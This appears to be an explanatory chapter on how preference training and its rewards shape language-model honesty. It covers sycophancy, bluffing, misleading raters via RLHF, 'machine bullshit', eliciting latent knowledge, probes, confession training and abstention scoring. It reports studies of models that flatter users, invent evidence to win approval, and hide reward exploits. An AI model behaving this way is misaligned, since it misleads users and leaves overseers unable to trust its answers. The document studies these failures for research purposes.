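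$$w = p + (1 - p)(0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.2) = 0.52 + 0.48p$$

The table compares these raters with two more careful groups.

| Model's chance of being right | Confident answer wins if raters catch every error | If they miss 40% | If they miss 40% and mark down abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 40% | 52% |
| 10% | 10% | 46% | 57% |
| 30% | 30% | 58% | 66% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% | 76% |
| 90% | 90% | 94% | 95% |

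If raters catch every error, a model earns the best ratings by abstaining when its chance of being right is below one half. If they miss 40% of errors, that threshold drops to one in six. If they also mark down abstentions, bluffing earns a higher rating than abstaining even when the model knows nothing.

Optimisation magnifies even a 57% majority. Suppose the reward model doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones on these questions either, so it gives every confident answer the same reward. A model that initially answers half the time, with a 10% chance of being right, will answer 94% of the time after training at $\beta = 10$. False replies rise from 45% of the total to about 85%. If the raters had caught every error, the same training would have stopped nearly all of the guessing.

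### Agreeing with the user

Raters can also reward a model for telling users what they already believe. Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse a user's stated or implied view even when it is wrong. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

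"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether human raters encourage models to agree with users. It used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful. A simple statistical model using these labels correctly predicted the raters' choices 71.3% of the time, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. But no single feature changed the chance that raters would prefer an answer by more than about six percentage points, and the raters also rewarded truthfulness.

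Sharma and colleagues then wrote prompts around 266 misconceptions. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored a sycophantic reply above a plain correction 95% of the time. That figure overstates the problem, because each sycophantic reply was the best of 4,096 attempts, while the plain correction gave no explanation. Against corrections that explained the mistake, the sycophantic reply usually scored lower, though it still scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Crowd workers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. As far as anyone knew, these workers didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, but they couldn't use the internet to check them.

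Shapira's team worked out when optimisation makes sycophancy worse. Let $a$ be the share of replies that agree with a user's mistake before training. The change in that share is

$$\frac{a(1-a)}{Z}\,(m_1 - m_0)$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over agreeing replies and $m_0$ is its average over correcting ones. A model that almost never agrees with the mistake has little to amplify, since $a(1-a)$ is close to zero. At high $\beta$, a few flattering replies with very high rewards can dominate $m_1$, even if corrections score better on average.

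Shapira and colleagues tested this with prompts that each contained a user's mistake. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Picking the best-scoring of several replies made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others, which matches the theory.

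Raters aren't the only source of the problem. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models at successive stages of training. They separated two behaviours that other studies often count together:

- **Deferring to a claim in the prompt.** Every base model already did this, and a professor's claim moved it more than an unreliable person's. A model that predicts human text presumably should do this, because writers give professors more weight too.
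- **Giving way to an objection.** Base models largely kept their answers when the user objected without giving a reason or an alternative. Every post-trained version gave way more often than its base model, even when the comparison covered only answers held with similar certainty.

When the objection named an alternative, most of the post-trained models gave up high-confidence answers about as often as low-confidence ones. If they were weighing evidence, they would give up high-confidence answers less often, so this seems closer to obedience. The models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, though, and the rates may be quite different in the leading chatbots of 2026. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) also points out that researchers haven't tested how people perceive the behaviour these studies count as sycophantic.

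### Approval without correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured approval and correctness separately. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with access to the passage. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote.

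The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. The researchers had too few ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This roughly imitated how the students checked code.

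| Task and reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialised reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. After training, the models' invented evidence was more convincing, their arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their programs were harder to read. One wrong program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The corresponding program from before training passed 58.3% of the full set and was easier to recognize as wrong.

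This looks like the bluffing example, but the question-answering experiments have a serious problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that the reward models never saw the passage. The generator saw only the beginning of it, and about 86–88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Under those conditions a model can't learn to be right, so it can learn little except persuasion. They also found that the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

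They reran the experiment with the general reward model, using a newer generator, letting it reason first, and giving both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer generator but removed the full passages, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The passages therefore explain most of the improvement in accuracy, and the newer generator or the reasoning must explain at least part of why accuracy stopped falling.

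The original researchers told Chandna and colleagues that they had limited the information deliberately, since real raters can't check everything. That is a reasonable scenario to study, but the paper presented its setup as standard and never mentioned these restrictions. The rerun covers only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. The programming result has a milder version of the same fault, with roughly a third of the problem descriptions cut short. The experiments are still evidence that training can teach persuasion when neither the generator nor its judge has the facts, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary training.

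### Indifference to the truth

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a case in which the model did have the facts. The term comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech produced without regard for whether it is true. He distinguished it from lying, which requires keeping track of the truth in order to avoid it.

In their simulated shop, the assistant had a list of product features, but the customer could see only prices. The researchers controlled whether the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, lacked it, or had no entry for it. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B told the customer that the product had the feature, before and after training for immediate user satisfaction.

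| What the assistant's table says | Claims the feature, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No entry | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

In the second row, a model filled in missing information with whatever would please the customer. The third row is worse because the model was given the right answer and usually contradicted it.

To measure indifference, Liang and colleagues asked the model multiple-choice questions about the same facts and took the probability of its first token as its internal belief. Their Bullshit Index is one minus the size of the correlation between that belief and the model's claims. An honest model scores near 0, and so does a consistent liar, because both base their claims on their beliefs. A score near 1 means that the claims are almost unrelated to the beliefs. Training raised the index by 0.285. The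 researchers conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting what it knew about the products, not confused about them.

Meanwhile, the share of replies with a top satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%. Customers who rated the conversation before the product arrived could not know which statements were false. After training, statements that were literally true but misleading, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks, also harmed customers' decisions nearly twice as much.

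The shop is close to a worst case, because the customer can't check anything and the reward is for pleasing them immediately. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, four kinds of misleading language increased much less, by around 8–10%. People also agreed little about which replies were misleading, scoring only 0.03–0.18 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. The claims about product features are better evidence, because the researchers could compare them with the table.

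### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI ran into this problem with ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

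The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The company didn't publish an experiment separating the effect of the buttons from that of the other changes.

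The standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' response and released the update. Its release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see the problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI called the release "the wrong call" and said it would let concerns about behaviour block future launches even when user tests looked good.

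Users' approval could hardly have revealed the problem, because it had helped cause it. A person who has just typed a mistaken belief is also a particularly bad judge of whether the reply should have agreed. Shapira's team conjecture that reward models will be more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also rate the answers, since a rater who shares the mistake will mark down the correction. They haven't tested this, but thumbs-up buttons do have users rate the answers to their own prompts. Hired raters judging a stranger's conversation don't always have their own opinions at stake.

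### Calibration after post-training

Training on preferences can also make a model's probabilities less informative. Minimising cross-entropy moves the probabilities towards the frequencies in the data, but maximising a reward does not. In the bull example, a 75% preference among raters became a 99% probability in the model's output, although nobody had become more certain of the answer.

The best-known case is GPT-4, which was less well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after post-training. Yet OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that post-training improved the model's factuality scores. A model can therefore become more accurate while its probabilities become less reliable indicators of whether its answers are right.

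*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) finds the same pattern across three versions of the open model Mistral-7B. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers, both trained with cross-entropy, were fairly well calibrated. A third version, further trained directly on preference pairs, was significantly miscalibrated. Because all three share the same base, the preference training is the likely cause.

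*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports an average gap of 21.2% between GPT-4o's confidence and its accuracy, which a correction using a small pretrained model reduced to 7.0%. For a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on preferences, the correction reduced the gap from 25.2% to 5.4%. Developers can apparently correct much of this miscalibration after training, at least on the questions in these tests.

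Models also differ in calibration for reasons unrelated to any one stage of training. On practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that 93% of the answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right, compared with only 55% of GPT-3.5's answers at a similar probability. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures don't show how well calibrated the newest chatbots are.

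### What ratings improve

Developers still have good reason to use human ratings rather than return to pure imitation. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 on rankings of its outputs to produce InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. People preferred the outputs of the version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The InstructGPT models were also more truthful, which is consistent with Kalai and colleagues' claim that post-training reduces common misconceptions.

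The studies of sycophancy support training on ratings more than their titles suggest. Reward models favour agreement on 30–40% of prompts containing a mistake, but they favour correction on most of the rest. In experiments by Sharma and colleagues, selecting replies with Claude 2's reward model reduced two forms of sycophancy, although the same reward model did better when prompted to value truthfulness. Reinforcement learning increased two forms, including one that selecting replies had reduced. In the corrected version of the reading experiment, a reward model trained on general preferences improved accuracy by 23 percentage points, even though no one rewarded correct answers directly.

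These results make sense if most raters prefer the truth when they can recognise it. Many common misconceptions are easy to look up, and an answer that contradicts itself is easy to spot. Training on ratings should reduce such errors, but it has much less effect on errors that look exactly like good answers.

This also makes the remaining errors harder to catch. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, of which raters catch 60, and training removes 50 of those 60. Raters then miss 40 of the remaining 50 errors. Their miss rate rises from 40% to 80%, even though they miss the same number of errors as before and the model makes half as many. The miss rate can therefore rise while the model improves. This doesn't explain the results of Wen and colleagues, because correctness hardly changed and they calculated the miss rates on questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

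### Better raters, sources and AI assistance

Expertise helps raters notice errors, but they also need time and information. The students in the programming experiment knew the language and could run the code, yet with a ten-minute limit they approved nearly half of the wrong programs the model wrote after training. The dataset's tests, written by people without a time limit, caught those errors. Three to five people with unlimited time had agreed on the correct answers to the reading questions, which the hurried raters often missed.

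Checking sources addresses the lack of information more directly. In the bluffing example, suppose raters with access to a source miss 10% of errors instead of 40%, but still mark down abstentions as before. Abstaining then wins whenever the model's chance of being right is below about 31%. If better instructions also stop raters from marking down abstentions, the threshold rises to 44%. A developer who improves only the checking will therefore still train the model to guess too often. Developers can also build preference pairs from fact-checks instead of raters' impressions, but no source will help with a question whose answer nobody knows.

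Developers can also correct the reward instead of changing how raters judge answers. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that prevents training from making a model more sycophantic. The penalty applies only when the user is wrong, so the developer needs a way to recognise the user's mistake. It also does not remove any sycophancy from pretraining.

AI assistance can save raters time by finding errors or looking up evidence. But *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) reviews research which found that help from a language model makes people better at checking claims, except when the model is convincingly wrong, which makes them worse. An assistant trained on the same kind of ratings as the model it checks could easily accept the same wrong answers. Giving the assistant separate access to sources would make its advice more useful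 and let the rater check the source as well as the argument.

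## Training on questions the trainers cannot check

More time, better sources and AI assistance help raters judge answers that somebody can eventually check. But a capable model may also work out things that nobody can check yet. It might infer from a company's payments that a merger is coming, or from a scan that a patient will fall ill in ten years. Developers who want the model to report these inferences have no reliable labels for them, so they usually plan to train it on questions people can answer and hope its honesty carries over to the rest.

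### Two policies with the same score

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains how this plan could fail. Latent knowledge is information that a model uses but that people can't observe. Suppose developers train a model only on questions that people answer confidently and correctly. The model could learn to answer honestly, by reporting what its own information implies, or it could learn to predict what a person would say. Both policies get every training question right, so they have the same training loss. They differ only on questions that people would get wrong, which the developers left out because they couldn't label them.

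Predicting the person is the indistinguishability target, and honest answering is as close as the model can get to the correctness target.

Mistakes in the labels can favour a model that predicts people's answers over an honest model, which predicts the right ones. Suppose people mislabel 1% of yes-or-no questions. If the mistakes are random, no policy can predict which labels are wrong, so the best strategy is to give each right answer a probability of 99%, for an average loss of 0.056 nats. But if the mistakes are systematic, for example because people always fall for the same trick, a model that predicts people can learn the pattern and reduce its loss to nearly zero. The honest model still has a loss of 0.056 nats per question, or about 560 nats over 10,000 questions.

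Christiano and colleagues suggest a loss that penalises an answer only when people are confident that another is better. This protects an honest model when people are unsure, but not when they are confidently wrong.

### The missing diamond

The main example in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault, using machinery too complicated for people to operate. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted footage, and the system carries out the actions whose footage they would rate highly.

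This procedure selects for footage in which the diamond looks safe, and keeping the diamond safe is only one way to get it. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. To predict that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft, the predictor has to take the photograph into account, so the information that something is wrong is somewhere in its calculations.

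To get at this information, the developers add a reporter, an extra output that draws on the predictor's calculations and answers questions in words. They train it on simple burglaries that people can follow on camera. Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in training:

- **The direct translator** finds the part of the predictor's calculations that represents the diamond's location and puts it into words.
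- **The human simulator** takes the predicted footage and works out what a person watching it would conclude.

The table gives their answers to the question "Is the diamond still there?"

| What happens | Camera shows | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system stops the thief | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond in full view | Empty stand | No | No |
| The thief covers the lens with a photograph and takes the diamond | Diamond | Yes | No |

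Training covers only the first two rows. If training produces the human simulator, the reporter is useless as a safeguard, because it approves the same footage people would have approved without it.

### Remedies and counterexamples

The Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit behind this work, tests proposals by looking for any situation, however unlikely, in which they would fail. In early 2022 it offered prizes for new ideas and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* lists a counterexample for each main family of proposals.

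One remedy is to get labels from someone who knows more than the observers: a person who operates the vault, tries to fool them, and then labels what really happened. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would get some of these questions wrong. But a reporter could simulate a very careful observer who checks for every trick a human operator might think of. It would answer the training questions correctly and still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

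The developers could use AI systems to extend what people understand. In debate, for example, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, who ideally has to settle only the small points on which they still disagree. Christiano and colleagues don't think such methods solve the problem, even if they work as intended. Training a network to discover a pattern can take less computation than finding an explanation that people can follow. A future network might predict how proteins fold long before any system using a similar amount of computation could explain why. Both debaters could then be honest and still leave the judge without the fact that matters. This argument concerns the worst case, and debate could still work well for answers that people can follow once someone explains them.

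Another remedy is to penalise complicated reporters, which only helps if the direct translator is simpler than the human simulator. It may be, since the human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason, while the direct translator only has to look up where the diamond is. But the lookup may itself be complicated. If the predictor represents the vault as individual atoms, the translator needs rules for recognising a diamond among them. As predictors grow, translation could become more complicated while human reasoning stays the same, until the penalty favours the human simulator.

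A cleverer proposal is to penalise a reporter whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state changes only slightly. In a series of thefts, for example, a screen showing a fake picture might slide in front of the camera, taking one second the first time, half a second the next, and so on. By the tenth theft, it moves into place between two frames, so the footage shows nothing unusual. The human simulator reports a theft nine times and then says that the diamond is safe, although the tenth theft is almost identical to the ninth. But a small internal change can represent a large change in the world. If the predictor stores its information as sentences, adding the word "not" is a tiny edit that reverses the meaning, and an honest reporter's answer would have to jump too.

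These counterexamples rule out a guarantee, but they don't show that any of the methods would usually fail. Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution is possible.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since proved that training that depends only on a model's behaviour can't guarantee an honest model, even if all the feedback is correct. In their example, a model reads measurements of temperature, rain and wind and answers questions about the weather. Its trainers can check its answers about the measurements, but not about sunshine, which nobody recorded. The proof doesn't establish how likely an honest model is, and it doesn't cover methods that examine the model's internal calculations, such as the complexity penalty and the test with small changes.

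### Learning from a weaker teacher

To measure how often a model goes beyond its trainers' knowledge, experimenters need questions that the trainers get wrong but the experimenters can grade. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI got such questions by using a small model as the trainer. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels.

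They measured how much of the accuracy gap between the two models the larger one recovered when trained on the small model's labels. If the small model is right 60% of the time, and the larger one reaches 90% with correct labels and 75% with the small model's labels, it has recovered half the gap. If the larger model copied the small model's answers exactly, it would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

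| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | More than 20%, and often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, but sometimes above 40% with teachers closer to the student's size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answers raters prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% |

The students nearly always did better than their teachers. Burns and colleagues also improved results on language questions by rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the label. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median share from about 25% to nearly 80%. But results were weakest on predicting preferences, which is what developers train reward models to do.

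The students also copied some of their teachers' mistakes. On the language questions, stopping training at the best moment would have raised the share recovered by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment required the correct labels. Burns and colleagues point out that, with unlimited data, a student trained this way should copy its teacher perfectly and recover nothing.

Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones did. This supports the hope that capable models will not learn the errors in bad labels, but Burns and colleagues warn that the experiment may make a teacher's mistakes easier to avoid than human mistakes would be. A large model has had little reason to learn a small model's mistakes, but it has been trained on a great deal of text containing human ones.

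In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) told a model how unreliable its evaluator was. The model saw a one-digit addition problem with a user's answer and had to say whether the answer was right. It earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for accepting one, depending on how suggestible the prompt said the evaluator was. After training, the researchers told the model that its evaluator wasn't suggestible at all, a case it had never seen in training.

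The model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. The result varied a lot between runs, and three of the nine runs did not move away from the original model's sycophancy. The test was also fairly easy, because rejecting a wrong answer already earned more reward than accepting it whenever an evaluator's suggestibility was below 1. The model had therefore been trained to be correct for evaluators who rewarded correctness. The developers also had to know how the evaluator went wrong to write the description, and they often won't know this for questions nobody can check.

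### Reading the answer from the activations

Developers can also train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations instead of its answers. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this on models they had deliberately made untruthful. They fine-tuned open models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a particular mistake when it contained Bob. For example, when checking addition problems with Bob in the prompt, the models accepted a sum if its first digit was one too high.

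Mallen and colleagues trained probes on easy questions with Alice in the prompt, then tested them on hard questions with Bob. The best type of probe closed 75% of the gap between tracking the mistakes and tracking the truth on average, but only 40% on a set of science questions. So the models' activations still contained much of the information about the right answer when their outputs were wrong. This is good evidence that probes can work, but the researchers had just trained these models on the right answers as well as the mistakes, so the activations were very likely to contain that information.

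Later studies disagree about how far probes generalise. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that wording alone predicts truth at close to chance on most of the datasets it examined, so probes that succeed there must use more than style. But *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on one task generally failed on others. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple facts using a model's early layers labelled true negated statements false and false ones true. Perhaps they had learned to detect whether a city and a country belong together, regardless of what the sentence said about them. Probes in the middle layers didn't have this problem.

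*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) helps explain the disagreement. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on one kind of truth, such as definitions or logic, worked well on the other kinds. But nearly all of them failed on sycophantic lies, in which the model dropped its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A probe had only about a 55% chance of ranking a random honest answer above a random sycophantic one, where guessing gives 50%. A developer needs the probe in exactly these cases, because the user's opinion and the model's own answer differ.

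A probe trained on every kind of example together, including sycophantic lies, did well on all of them, so the activations contain a general signal of truthfulness. But finding it required sycophantic lies that the researchers could identify. They identified these by comparing the model's answers with and without the user's opinion, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. This comparison wouldn't work for a model that predicted human opinion even when no user had stated one.

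Post-training seems to make sycophantic lies harder to detect. Probes trained on several kinds of truth scored 0.74 on these lies in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.62 in the chat version. When the researchers pushed the activations along the general direction, the model's answers got slightly worse, so the model may not use this signal to produce its answers.

### Training models to confess

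Instead of reading the activations, developers can train the model to report its own faults. In confession training, the model answers as usual and then writes a separate report on its answer. The developers try to shield this report from the rewards that encourage dishonest answers. According to Yona and colleagues, Joglekar and colleagues (2025) found that models could learn to confess to intentional safety violations, but that this did not carry over to hallucinations.

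Yona and colleagues' explanation is that a model can't confess to an error it can't detect. A model that breaks a rule on purpose has information about what it did, whereas a model that invents a birthday may have no internal sign that the date is false. This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete, because the confidence scores in the studies they review suggest that a model often has some evidence of an error that it could report. Researchers could separate ignorance from concealment by checking whether a probe can detect the hallucinations that the model fails to confess.

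*Split Personality Training* (2026) reports a success that this explanation would predict. The researchers trained a second, honest persona to reveal what a model's usual persona hides. They tested it on a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit invented flaws in its reward and to hide this. The honest persona detected the behaviour with 96% accuracy. When the researchers activated it on an empty conversation, it also listed the specific exploits in many cases. They acknowledge that the method relies somewhat on shortcuts in the training data, but an outside observer couldn't have guessed the invented exploits from general knowledge. The model had learned the facts it was hiding, so the result provides little evidence about errors that a model has no information about.

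### Whether honesty is easier to learn

Optimists reply that even if the two policies score the same in training, the honest one may be more likely to emerge. A model that predicts events well has already worked out what is happening. To answer honestly, it only has to put that into words, whereas predicting a person's answer also requires working out what the person would notice and believe. Harris and colleagues note that neural networks tend to learn simpler patterns first. Even Christiano and colleagues considered it plausible at first sight that honesty on easy questions would carry over to hard ones.

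Pretraining has already taught a language model to predict people. Answering honestly may therefore require more new learning than predicting people does, even if it would be simpler for a model starting from scratch.

Systematic mistakes in the labels add to this disadvantage. Training can be roughly approximated as choosing the policy with the smallest total of description length and loss. With 1% systematic mistakes in 10,000 questions, the honest policy's extra loss of 560 nats is about 808 bits, so its description has to be at least that much shorter. With a million questions and the same 1% of mistakes, it has to be about 80,800 bits shorter. Real training follows this rule only loosely, but a developer with biased raters may do better with a small set of carefully checked labels than with a huge set of ordinary ones. Christiano and colleagues similarly argue that if 10,000 examples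 are enough to teach honest answering, training can tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000.

The evidence on model size is mixed. Larger students copied fewer of a small model's mistakes, but larger models repeated more human misconceptions in the original TruthfulQA experiments. Those experiments didn't train models on a weaker teacher's labels, so the results aren't directly comparable. A better test would repeat the weak-to-strong experiment with labels from people who make systematic mistakes. If larger models copied fewer of those mistakes too, even after long training, the optimists would have a much stronger case.

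Researchers could also build a real version of the diamond test, with pairs of situations that look identical to the trainers but differ in a fact that only the model and the experimenters can find out. An honest model's answers would change with the hidden fact, unlike a human simulator's. But the experimenters need to know the fact to grade the answers, so a model could pass every such test and still switch to predicting human answers when nobody knows the truth.

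## Rewarding correct answers and admitted uncertainty

For many questions in mathematics, programming and general knowledge, developers have the right answers and can reward a model for giving them. A model that predicts what people would say gets no reward for copying their mistakes. But developers still have to decide how to score "I don't know", and the usual choice teaches the model to guess.

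### Training with a verifier

In mathematics, a verifier compares the model's final answer with a known solution and treats 1.5 and 3/2 as the same. For code, it runs the program on a set of tests. For factual questions, it checks whether the answer exactly matches a reference answer, or a second language model checks whether the two agree. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else.

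A widely used training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model answer each question several times. It scores each answer by taking its reward, subtracting the average reward for that question's answers and dividing by their standard deviation. Training then makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. Suppose a model answers a question eight times, once correctly, five times incorrectly and twice with "I don't know".

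| Reply | Result if right earns 1 and the rest 0 | Result if wrong answers lose a point |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +2.65 | +2.12 |
| "I don't know" | −0.38 | +0.71 |
| Wrong | −0.38 | −0.71 |

The usual reward gives 0 to both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so it discourages them equally. If none of the eight answers is right, they all earn 0 and the model learns nothing from them. An abstention can therefore never score above the group's average, so this reward can make abstaining rarer but not more common.

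A model with a chance $p$ of being right earns $p$ on average by answering and nothing by abstaining. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that, whatever a model believes about the answer, at least one guess has a higher expected score than abstaining.

They also measured how much guessing this can produce, using 4,326 factual questions from the SimpleQA test. When the prompt didn't mention scoring, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and didn't answer the rest. When the prompt told it to always make its best guess, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong, which is nearly ten extra wrong answers for each extra right one. The older o4-mini guessed without being told to, getting 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. If only right answers count, o4-mini scores higher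 than GPT-5-mini did without the instruction to guess.

### How sure a model should be before it answers

Some school exams discourage guessing by deducting marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose doing the same for language models and stating the deduction in the question. Choose a confidence threshold $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. The expected score for answering is then

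$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$, so answering is worthwhile only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold. The rule applies as follows to a model that is 60% sure.

| Threshold | Penalty for an error | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
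| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

The September 2025 version of the paper misprints the penalty for a confidence threshold of 0.75 as 2. A penalty of 2 would set the threshold at two-thirds, so a model that was 70% sure would answer when it should abstain.

The right threshold depends on how much harm an error would do. An invented acronym does less harm than a wrong weight limit for a lift, and a developer can't know in advance what each user will do with an answer. A model that suits one user will be too cautious or too bold for another unless the prompt states the threshold, which lets the model answer more freely when errors would do less harm.

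A model that is told the threshold may still misjudge how likely its answers are to be correct. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with the scoring stated in the prompt. All four abstained more as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 they all scored below zero, the score they would have received for answering "I don't know" to every question.

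### Training with a penalty for errors

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied the penalty for errors during training. Right answers earned 1, abstentions 0 and errors −1, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of one half. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents. For comparison, they trained the same model with a binary reward that treated abstentions as errors.

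| Documents | Training reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None (original model) | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| No | Binary | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% |
| No | Separate score for abstaining | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |
| Yes | None (original model) | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Yes | Binary | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Yes | Separate score for abstaining | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The binary reward produced the most correct answers and almost eliminated abstention. Scoring abstentions separately lowered accuracy by about four percentage points but lowered the error rate by 41 points without documents and 20 points with them. The loss of accuracy was larger for Qwen2.5-7B without documents, where average accuracy over four sets of questions fell from 28.6% with the binary reward to 18.6% with the separate score, while errors fell from 70.6% to 12.9%.

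Wei and colleagues also tried adding or subtracting half a point for each abstention. Errors still lose one point, so these rewards move the threshold to 75% and 25%, respectively. The last two columns of the table show how the resulting models would score per 100 questions under two different penalties.

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score if errors cost 1 | Score if errors cost 3 |
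|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a neutral reward for abstaining is best and that a positive one encourages too much abstention. But how much is too much depends on the user's penalty for errors. The paper's score deducts one point per error, and for a user who loses three, the positive reward would have been better.

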